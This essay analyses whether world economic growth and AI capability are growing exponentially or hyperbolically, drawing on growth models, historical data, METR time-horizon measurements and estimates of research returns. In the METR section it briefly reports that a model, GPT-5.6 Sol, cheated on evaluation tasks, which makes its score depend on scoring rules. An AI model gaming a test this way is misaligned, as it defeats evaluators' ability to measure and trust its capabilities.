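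Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. His model leaves out natural resources, and he shows that if production uses them up, a similar model can produce a collapse instead of an explosion. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that standard theories of innovation can explain both the long acceleration of growth and its steadier recent pace once they account for falling birth rates. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that in the most plausible of these theories, as in Jones's growth model, steady growth requires a growing population. Growth can be faster than exponential only if higher output also increases the population.

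AI could restore that link without anyone having more children. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can build more computers and run more artificial researchers on them. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes this as turning money into researchers. On this reading, hyperbolic growth could resume, and the last sixty years would be an interruption.

That forecast depends on AI systems being good enough inventors to replace human ones. The history of farming populations can't establish this, though it may show how an economy behaves when output creates more inventors.

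### Hanson's chain of exponentials

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, one after another. He used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. His preferred model has three of these periods, or growth modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of growth |
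|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, more slowly than his estimate for the industrial growth mode. He explained the difference by saying that the change from farming to industry was still incomplete. His equation allows one mode to replace another quickly or slowly. In the best fit, farming replaced foraging quite sharply, as one would expect if the two competed for the same land. The change from farming to industry took far longer because the two helped each other.

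Hanson also tried adding four exponentials together, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He could easily interpret three of them, but the 58-year one seemed mainly to smooth the change from farming to industry.

Both versions of Hanson's exponential model missed the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the exponentials, because Hanson could adjust eight numbers in each version, and a simple hyperbola has at most three. Neither version has matched growth since 2000. If the economy had been moving towards doubling every 6.3 years, its growth should have been rising towards 12% a year. Even doubling every 15 years would have required faster growth than the world has had.

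The paper is best known for its forecast of a fourth growth mode. Farming sped up growth about 240-fold, and industry then sped it up about 150-fold. If the next change is of similar size, the economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson's estimates of when the fourth mode might begin depend on what he assumes the modes have in common. One set of assumptions gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

He worked through an example in which the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041. In the first year, the growth rate is 6% higher than before, rising from 3% to about 3.2%, for example. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. For AI, this reading implies a long period of ordinary growth, then a transition of a few years, then exponential growth at a new rate.

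The speed of the new mode is much less certain than the estimate of a few weeks suggests. Hanson's sum of four exponentials gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years. He checked his method by fitting it to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. But industry was already well under way in 1900, and extending a growth mode that has started is much easier than predicting a new one.

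Hanson's chain of growth modes also somewhat resembles a hyperbola. Output doubled about nine times during the foraging mode, and the doubling time then halved about eight times in the transition to farming. During farming, output doubled nearly eight times, and the doubling time then halved about seven times in the transition to industry. The growth rate therefore rose almost in proportion to output, as in Kremer's model, but in large steps.

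If the steps continued, the economy would also reach infinite size in a finite time. Suppose a growth mode with a two-week doubling time lasted for nine doublings, or 18 weeks. A mode 200 times as fast would complete nine doublings in less than a day, and the one after that in a few minutes. Hanson thought an endless series of such steps was unreasonable and expected the economy to meet physical limits within a few decades of the next change.

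Roodman's main complaint is that the chain has no mechanism. He points out that, taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that farming and industry were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago but were too small to notice. Hanson suggests a better explanation, that some modes of growth become possible only when the economy reaches a threshold of size, density or technology. But nobody has calculated the past thresholds from first principles, as Fermi could for his nuclear pile, so the theory gives little help in locating the next one.

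### How gradual was the Industrial Revolution?

The Industrial Revolution used to look more abrupt than it does now. In the 1960s the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 2% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3% a year from 1801 to 1831. Nicholas Crafts lowered these estimates in the 1980s to about 1.3% and 2%. Output per person grew by about 0.5% a year even in the later period.

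Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were small parts of the economy, and the older estimates gave them too much weight. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy grows by 10% a year while everything else grows by 1%, the whole economy grows by less than 1.5%. Rapid growth in one industry can therefore take decades to show in the national figures.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a plot of British output over the centuries, with the comment "Industrial Revolution? What Industrial Revolution?" Alexander uses it to illustrate Christiano's view that even the most important technologies change the economy gradually. He calls the plot a smooth exponential. It is smooth, but it isn't exponential, because the growth rate rose. On Crafts's figures, the doubling time of British output fell from about a century in the 1760s and 1770s to about 35 years in the early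 nineteenth century.

This reading is about how abruptly growth changed, and it is consistent with either a hyperbola or a chain with slow transitions. The industrial transition in Hanson's own model is very gradual. If this reading is right, history offers no example of an entire economy suddenly growing many times as fast, and people who expect AI to cause such a jump need to explain why it would spread faster than steam engines did.

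They might reply that AI software is easier to copy. They could also measure the transition relative to how fast the economy was already growing. The change in British growth took roughly 50 to 80 years, less than the century British output had been taking to double. The world economy now doubles in about 20 years, so a change that took the same fraction of the doubling time would last 10 to 16 years. That could be uncomfortably quick, even though the British change was gradual.

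Output figures may also miss much of what changed. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that the singularity happened in the long nineteenth century, when work and everyday life changed beyond recognition. Statisticians have trouble pricing a railway journey in an age that had no railways. One version of DeLong's long-run series adds an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman rejected the adjustment because goods improved before 1800 too, and nobody can say by how much.

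Even the steady growth since then may not be exponential. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital can't explain, and economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage each year. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that it rises by roughly the same amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. Productivity would then grow linearly between these increases, so its percentage growth rate would fall until the next one. Total output could still grow exponentially if labour and capital grew fast enough.

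### Can the record tell the curves apart?

Growth was much faster in 1900 than in 5000 BC under both the hyperbola and the chain of exponentials, but the two models differ on what happened between the big changes. If the chain is right, farming societies should have grown at a roughly constant average rate from about 5000 BC until industry began, while the hyperbola implies that their growth sped up throughout. This makes the farming era the best period for testing the two models, although its data are some of the worst.

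In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined that data and found very little support for hyperbolic growth. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

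Other long-run series offer little independent confirmation. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this is partly because researchers copy and adjust each other's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Angus Maddison, who produced the standard estimates of world output, relied heavily on one historical atlas for population before 1500. Roodman uses the same atlas for the centuries before Christ, and Kremer uses it for dates up to 1900.

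The output figures are also partly guesswork. Roodman assumes everyone lived on the equivalent of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and earlier. For later periods, he assumes income per person rose and fell with population between the few dates for which Maddison made estimates. As a result, income per person in his series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off.

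Conclusions about early growth can depend heavily on individual guesses about past population. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano gave a simple reason to believe that growth sped up before industry. Standard estimates have the population growing about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes. But he conceded that if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, which is much more plausible.

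DeLong's figures are just as fragile. If 250 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the average doubling time would be about 1,680 years before that date and about 1,960 years from then until 1500, so the acceleration before 1500 would disappear. A change of this size is well within the uncertainty, since one database that Roodman cites gives a margin of error of ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Hanson's average error of less than 2% is therefore better evidence that his equations are flexible than that they describe Stone Age growth correctly.

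Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700 and estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's strict proportionality, where B is 1, but includes both exponential growth and a fairly strong hyperbola. Roodman objected that Garfinkel often tested whether B is exactly 1, when any value above 0 eventually leads to infinity. The objection is fair, but it makes the hyperbola harder to test, because growth with a small positive B looks almost exponential over a few doublings.

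Archaeologists also estimate past population growth from radiocarbon dates, since a larger population leaves more charcoal and bone behind. The dates suggest that growth surged at different times in different regions, often around when intensive farming began. Roodman found this evidence the best part of Garfinkel's work, and thinks it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes. Christiano doubts that the method can track growth rates among people who were changing how they lived and what they left behind. He also thinks that a continuous process with plenty of random variation would produce similar surges.

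Counting transitions can't settle whether growth followed a smooth curve, because there have been only two at world scale since people began foraging, one to farming and one to industry. Farming began separately in several places, which gives historians more cases to compare, but industry began once and spread. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820. That is mild evidence against a smooth curve, but not enough to reject it.

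Garfinkel relies partly on how different farming economies were from industrial ones. Farmers depended on muscle and land, most people couldn't read, and organised research hardly existed. He describes the historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and those machines led to more research. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Allen's account is a partial answer, because each cause led to the next, but these changes took centuries, so they weren't very sudden.

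So the record rules out one exponential for all of human history, but we can't tell from it whether growth followed a noisy hyperbola or a series of exponentials. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the accelerating curve a reasonable though ambiguous fit, which seems about right. Christiano thinks the choice hardly changes his forecast, because growth has sped up in both cases. He would assign a significant chance of acceleration to each future doubling of output, and his summary of what history implies about a coming takeoff is "maybe, maybe not".

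### Erdil's takeoff estimate

In *Hyperbolic takeoff* (2022), the forecaster Ege Erdil tried to get more than that out of the record. He assumed that once AI could do people's work, its output would follow a hyperbola:

speed of improvement = r × x^(1 + B)

Here x is AI's output as a share of today's world output, and r sets the pace. Erdil took B to be about 0.5, based on Roodman's fit to human history. He argued that B has no units of time, so a civilisation that did everything a thousand times as fast would have the same B.

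He then estimated r from the AI industry. AI revenue rose from about $50 billion in 2021 to $60 billion in 2022, an increase of about 0.01% of world output, while investment was about 0.1% of world output. With B at 0.5, those figures make r about 3, roughly 60 times the value for human history. If the whole world economy went into improving AI from the day AI could replace people, output would first double after about 70 days and become infinite in about eight months.

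Erdil suggested that, in practice, at most 10% to 20% of the economy could be redirected like this. Allowing for that limit and his other uncertainties, he got a median of three months, or about a year if he used other forecasters' expectations of how large the economy would be. When he modeled AI taking over tasks gradually, world output typically grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. Some of these runs met Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, and others met his definition of a fast one.

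These results depend heavily on B. The table repeats the eight-month calculation with the same figures for revenue and investment, changing only B.

| B | r | Time until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | never (doubles about every 7 years) |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | about 19 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | about 8 months |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | about 3 months |
| 1 | 100 | less than 4 days |

The results vary so much because investment in AI was only about a thousandth of world output. Erdil had to extend the curve over a thousandfold increase, and each extra 0.1 in B doubles the speed of growth at the top of that range. His estimate of B was uncertain by about 0.1 either way. Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 runs from a slowly weakening exponential to Erdil's hyperbola, and Kremer's strict version gives an explosion within a week.

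AI would also probably not have the same B as human history. Erdil is right that merely speeding up a process leaves B unchanged, but AI would also change what B depends on. For farmers, B depended on how much food an extra worker could grow and how many children families had. For AI, it would depend on how much research an extra computer can do and how quickly ideas get harder to find, neither of which can be measured from ancient population data.

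## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially or faster

Direct measurements of AI cover only a few years, but they don't require guesses about ancient populations. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On METR's measure, AI has improved roughly exponentially since 2019, and the doubling time has probably fallen from about seven months to about four. The fall is hard to interpret because it could be the start of a long acceleration or a single change of pace. It also depends on the scale METR uses.

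### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating AI models by the length of the tasks they can do in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to work as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For the rest, METR estimated the times.

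Each AI model then attempts the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to assuming that

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the odds of success on a four-hour task are one to four, so the model succeeds 20% of the time.

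A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The horizon is also an average, which hides differences between tasks of similar length. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

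Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to March 2025, and that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison is evidence against hyperbolic growth up to early 2025, but it doesn't include later models.

### The doubling time since 2025

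Estimates of the doubling time have mostly fallen since then.

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025, original estimate | about 7 months |
| 2024 only | about 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| 2023 onwards, original tasks | 165 days |
| 2023 onwards, enlarged set of tasks | 131 days |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). The last two come from METR (2026), which enlarged its test to 228 tasks in January 2026. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days with both the old and new sets of tasks, but the recent doubling time was a fifth shorter with the new set. So part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test. The new set includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

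On some estimates, horizons were growing about tenfold a year by then, compared with about threefold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, attributes much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had been devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to it. That share can't grow forever, so the analysis predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which would make the acceleration temporary.

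The measurements soon became too uncertain to test that prediction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable because its test set had too few long tasks.

Then METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The difference is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

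*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents updated measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

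The doubling time is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. If those times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the measured doubling time would be too long.

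### A prediction that growth would level off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. On that curve, the gain per month peaked on 6 June 2025. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and mainly wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

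A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's readings for leading models around the date of this curve's turning point were between an hour and a half and two hours, so the curve levels off between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't include, had passed that ceiling before they published. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about three times the ceiling in the month their paper came out, and even the lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol is about as high.

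The curve fit the older data closely partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured errors. It typically missed by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential. But they squared errors in minutes, so a 20-minute miss on a three-hour horizon counts a hundred times as much as a two-minute miss on a two-minute horizon, although the second is proportionally far worse. The newest few models therefore almost determine the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a twofold error the same weight anywhere on the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits by their errors in minutes isn't fair.

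Their second model deserves more attention because it includes a cause. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering, each following its own logistic curve. The base model's turning point was in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the turning point for reasoning was due in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, with room for little more than one further doubling.

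This prediction has also done badly so far, though the evidence is weaker. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, they would have reached just under seven hours in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that in February. METR found in its November update that gains were still exponential four months after the curves were supposed to separate, at least on tasks with answers that a computer can check. But four months isn't long, and progress could slow without anyone noticing once models score above a test's reliable range.

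Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered logistic curves keeps growing until the last curve flattens. In the idealised case they analyse, the growth rate falls each time a technology levels off, so doubling times get longer. METR's doubling times have instead become shorter. New technologies could offset the slowdown, as reasoning did in 2024. A long record of exponential growth may depend on a series of such inventions, and that series could stop. Ge and colleagues are right that nobody can guarantee another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

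### Why a few doublings settle little

The next table compares two processes whose first doubling takes seven months. In one, every later doubling also takes seven months. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings completed | Months if each takes 7 months | Months if each is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 28 | 24 |
| 8 | 56 | 40 |
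| 14 | 98 | 54 |
| No limit | never finishes | 70 |

The two processes reach their fourth doubling only four months apart, a gap that a single late model release could explain. They reach their fourteenth almost four years apart, and the second process would reach infinity 16 months after its own fourteenth doubling.

Forecasters have a harder problem than the one in the table, because they don't know the starting speed either. Between February 2019 and March 2025, horizons doubled about ten times in 73 months. Exponential growth gives that total if every doubling takes 7.3 months. Hyperbolic growth also gives it if the first doubling takes 11.2 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, so that the last takes 4.3 months. The two curves meet at both ends and differ by at most a factor of about 2.5 in between. That gap is close to the error that ErnestScribbler considered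 for the human times alone.

The next few doublings would separate these two curves much faster, because the exponential would still double every 7.3 months while the hyperbola would double in less than four. Actual doubling times of around four months look more like the hyperbola, but they look just as much like an exponential that sped up once in 2023 or 2024. To rule that out, METR would have to see the doubling time fall again, to three months and then to two.

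One failed hyperbolic forecast doesn't refute every hyperbolic curve. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader pointed out that this curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August, and called this strong evidence against the model. It was good evidence against that curve, but a curve whose doubling time shrinks by 5% with each doubling would also have been far below four hours.

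### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities than METR's software tasks. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. This puts old models that took easy tests on the same scale as new models that took hard ones. As with chess ratings, a given gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a test by a fixed factor. So if the index rises in a straight line over time, those odds grow exponentially, and if it keeps bending upward, they grow faster than exponentially.

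The clearest report of an upward bend in the trend concerns one company, Anthropic. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the company's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

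Gaining twice as many points per year means the odds double in half the time. A single change of slope would only replace one exponential with a steeper one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that another description also fits the data quite well. In this version, Anthropic's models jumped substantially when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. A steadily steepening curve might fit too, since one company's releases over a year are too few to rule it out.

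Outsiders can't settle this question by examining the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Progress on benchmarks may also differ from progress on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google had published for AI performance on their internal tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay reaching any given horizon by about five doublings without changing the shape of the curve. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much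 more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026, so the gap widened over that period.

### The same chess games on two scales

Even perfect data couldn't show whether AI capability is growing exponentially or faster until people agreed on how to measure it. For example, in his second post on the singularity for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Ed Felten plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power grew exponentially and the programs' algorithms improved at a similar pace.

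Felten used this to question Good's argument. If designing better machines is like playing better chess, then exponentially more intelligence would bring only linear improvements in design. In his version, the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence at time T grows roughly like T × log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. Felten, who had studied how much more computers can achieve with more resources, found this very plausible.

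Ord's point about Elo ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies here, because each gain of 120 points doubles the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If a program gained 50 points a year for 30 years, its rating would rise by 1,500 points. Its odds of beating its original version would double every 2.4 years and end up more than 5,000 times as high. The same game results would therefore show linear growth in rating and exponential growth in odds.

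This removes the reason for calling chess progress slow, but it doesn't show that machine design has good returns. To show that, we would need to know how much sooner a better designer produces the next improvement, which neither Felten's straight line nor Ord's exponential measures.

Time horizons have a similar problem, because equal steps in hours needn't be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

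Leading models took roughly two years to make the first of those gains and about one year to make the second. On METR's scale, progress doubled in speed. On Fithian's scale, it sped up by more than that, because the second gain was also much larger. Here a better scale makes the acceleration look stronger, though a better scale could easily have made it look weaker.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that AI capability can be measured in units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. We need such units to say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Existing measures can rank two models, but they can't show how much better one is than the other. Lewis's objection is strongest for "general capability", which nobody knows how to measure. It has less force against a narrow claim such as "the length of METR's tasks that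 models complete half the time doubles every four months", because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on what general capability is.

### A time horizon could become infinite

The time horizon can even go to infinity while AI improves only modestly. In METR's formula, this happens if β falls to zero, which would make long tasks no harder than short ones. The table shows a hypothetical AI system whose odds of success on one-minute tasks stay at 64 to 1, a success rate of about 98%.

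| β | Time horizon at 50% success | Success rate on 64-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 minutes | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68 hours | 89% |
| 0.25 | about 280,000 hours | 96% |
| 0 | infinite | 98% |

If β fell by the same amount every year, the horizon would reach infinity on a definite date, as in hyperbolic growth, while the success rate on hour-long tasks would rise from 50% to 98% and stop there. A contributor to the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thought that β's recent trend made an infinite horizon plausible. But the contributor preferred to extrapolate the horizon itself, because the trend in β was noisy and, across all companies, became statistically significant only with Claude Opus 4.5.

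Ord compares this with an error in the early mathematics of black holes. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description, a quantity goes to infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates. Similarly, if an engineer measures a machine by its average time between failures, that time goes to infinity as the machine approaches perfect reliability, while its success rate only approaches 100%.

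Ord describes an infinite time horizon as perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test. METR's formula doesn't require even that, since the system in the table has an infinite horizon but still fails about one task in 65. Such a system might be unable to learn from experience on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Ord adds that a longer horizon needn't make AI development faster, because the horizon measures how long tasks are, not how fast the work is done.

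### Which claims survive a change of scale

Some changes of scale are harmless and others can turn one kind of growth into another.

| Change of scale | Is the doubling time the same? | Does a shrinking doubling time still shrink? | Does an infinite date stay infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a constant, as when all human times are too low by half | yes | yes | yes |
| Raise to a fixed power, as when squaring every reading | no | yes | yes |
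| Take the logarithm, as when turning odds into Elo ratings | no | not always | yes |
| Convert to a score with a maximum, such as a success rate | no | not always | no |

The first two changes therefore preserve the distinction between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth, but the third does not. Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth and doubly exponential growth into exponential growth. Two people who agree about every AI system built so far can therefore disagree about whether progress is accelerating if one plots odds and the other plots ratings.

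Ord points out that a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. He calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, and his condition for a singularity holds for both measures in a similar pair or for neither. Odds and ratings are similar, but a time horizon and general intelligence may not be. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, so AI's ability could grow without limit on checkable tasks and level off on everything else.

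No finite amount of data can establish a singularity. Researchers can detect rising growth rates, but whether the growth rate of AI capability is rising depends on the scale used to measure capability.

Claims about order and time avoid the difficulty because they don't depend on how the vertical axis is scaled. A model that beats another at every task scores higher on any scale that ranks models correctly. The date when AI first completes a particular job and the number of months between model generations don't depend on the scale either. We can therefore check a forecast that AI will do a month-long software project by a certain date without deciding whether the curve leading up to it was exponential.

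## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough

Charts of AI capability mostly record progress that people made, so they can't show what will happen once AI systems do the research. That depends largely on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1, in which case each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. Estimates of r for AI tend to fall a little above 1, but their ranges extend well below it. Most of them also leave out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and accounting for those could cut r by two-thirds.

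### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of research effort with the growth of results in several fields. They found that maintaining the same rate of progress took more and more researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

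Ideas about chips got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to cancel out the gains, so the same figures give a high r. An 18-fold rise in effort is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled about every two years over the period, or about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Forethought gives a similar figure for computing power per dollar.

The value of r appears very different for the American economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, close to Bloom and colleagues' own estimate of 0.32.

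Erdil and colleagues then examined how much they could infer from those data. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, so the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Researchers can use such data to estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, but can learn very little about either number alone. For estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of figures provide about as much information as three independent observations. This is a problem for forecasting a takeoff, because the difference between λ and β determines how quickly doubling times shrink.

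Even the ratio depends on assuming that research effort affects productivity. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 randomly resampled versions of the data, and six gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra researchers slowed progress. They conclude that the figures are only weak evidence that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, has any effect on productivity.

Part of the trouble is deciding whose effort to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they couldn't construct a data series covering all of that research. Erdil and colleagues had the same problem with Stockfish, an open-source chess program for which they estimated an r of about 0.8. The number of people who write leading chess programs is small and can grow quickly, while the number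 of researchers working on game-playing programs in general grows more slowly. Counting the slower-growing group gives a higher r for the same program.

### Chollet's argument from science

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet drew a stronger conclusion from the difficulty of research. He argued that science advances only linearly, even though it already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. In his judgment, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people worked on it in the later period.

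Chollet blamed friction that increases as a field grows. The remaining problems get harder, researchers struggle to keep up with each other's work, and newcomers have to study longer before they can contribute. He expected self-improving AI to run into the same friction.

Chollet's comparison with physics leaves out a feedback loop that AI research may have. A discovery that halves the cost of running an artificial researcher lets a company run twice as many on the same chips, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists. His example therefore tests how hard ideas are to find when the workforce grows for other reasons. Physics also has no agreed unit of progress, so calling its progress "linear" is a judgment about how important each period's discoveries were.

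AI has not advanced linearly since 2017 on the measures forecasters use most, such as METR's time horizons. But spending on chips and researchers also grew exponentially, and someone who believed in Chollet's friction would expect steady progress to require that.

His claim about self-improvement is only now becoming testable, because AI did very little AI research when he wrote. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers now have a self-improvement loop they could measure, but neither result shows whether it accelerates.

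### Estimates for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. The ratio of the two rates is called r. If software efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2. If the number of researchers doubles every five months instead, r is about 0.8.

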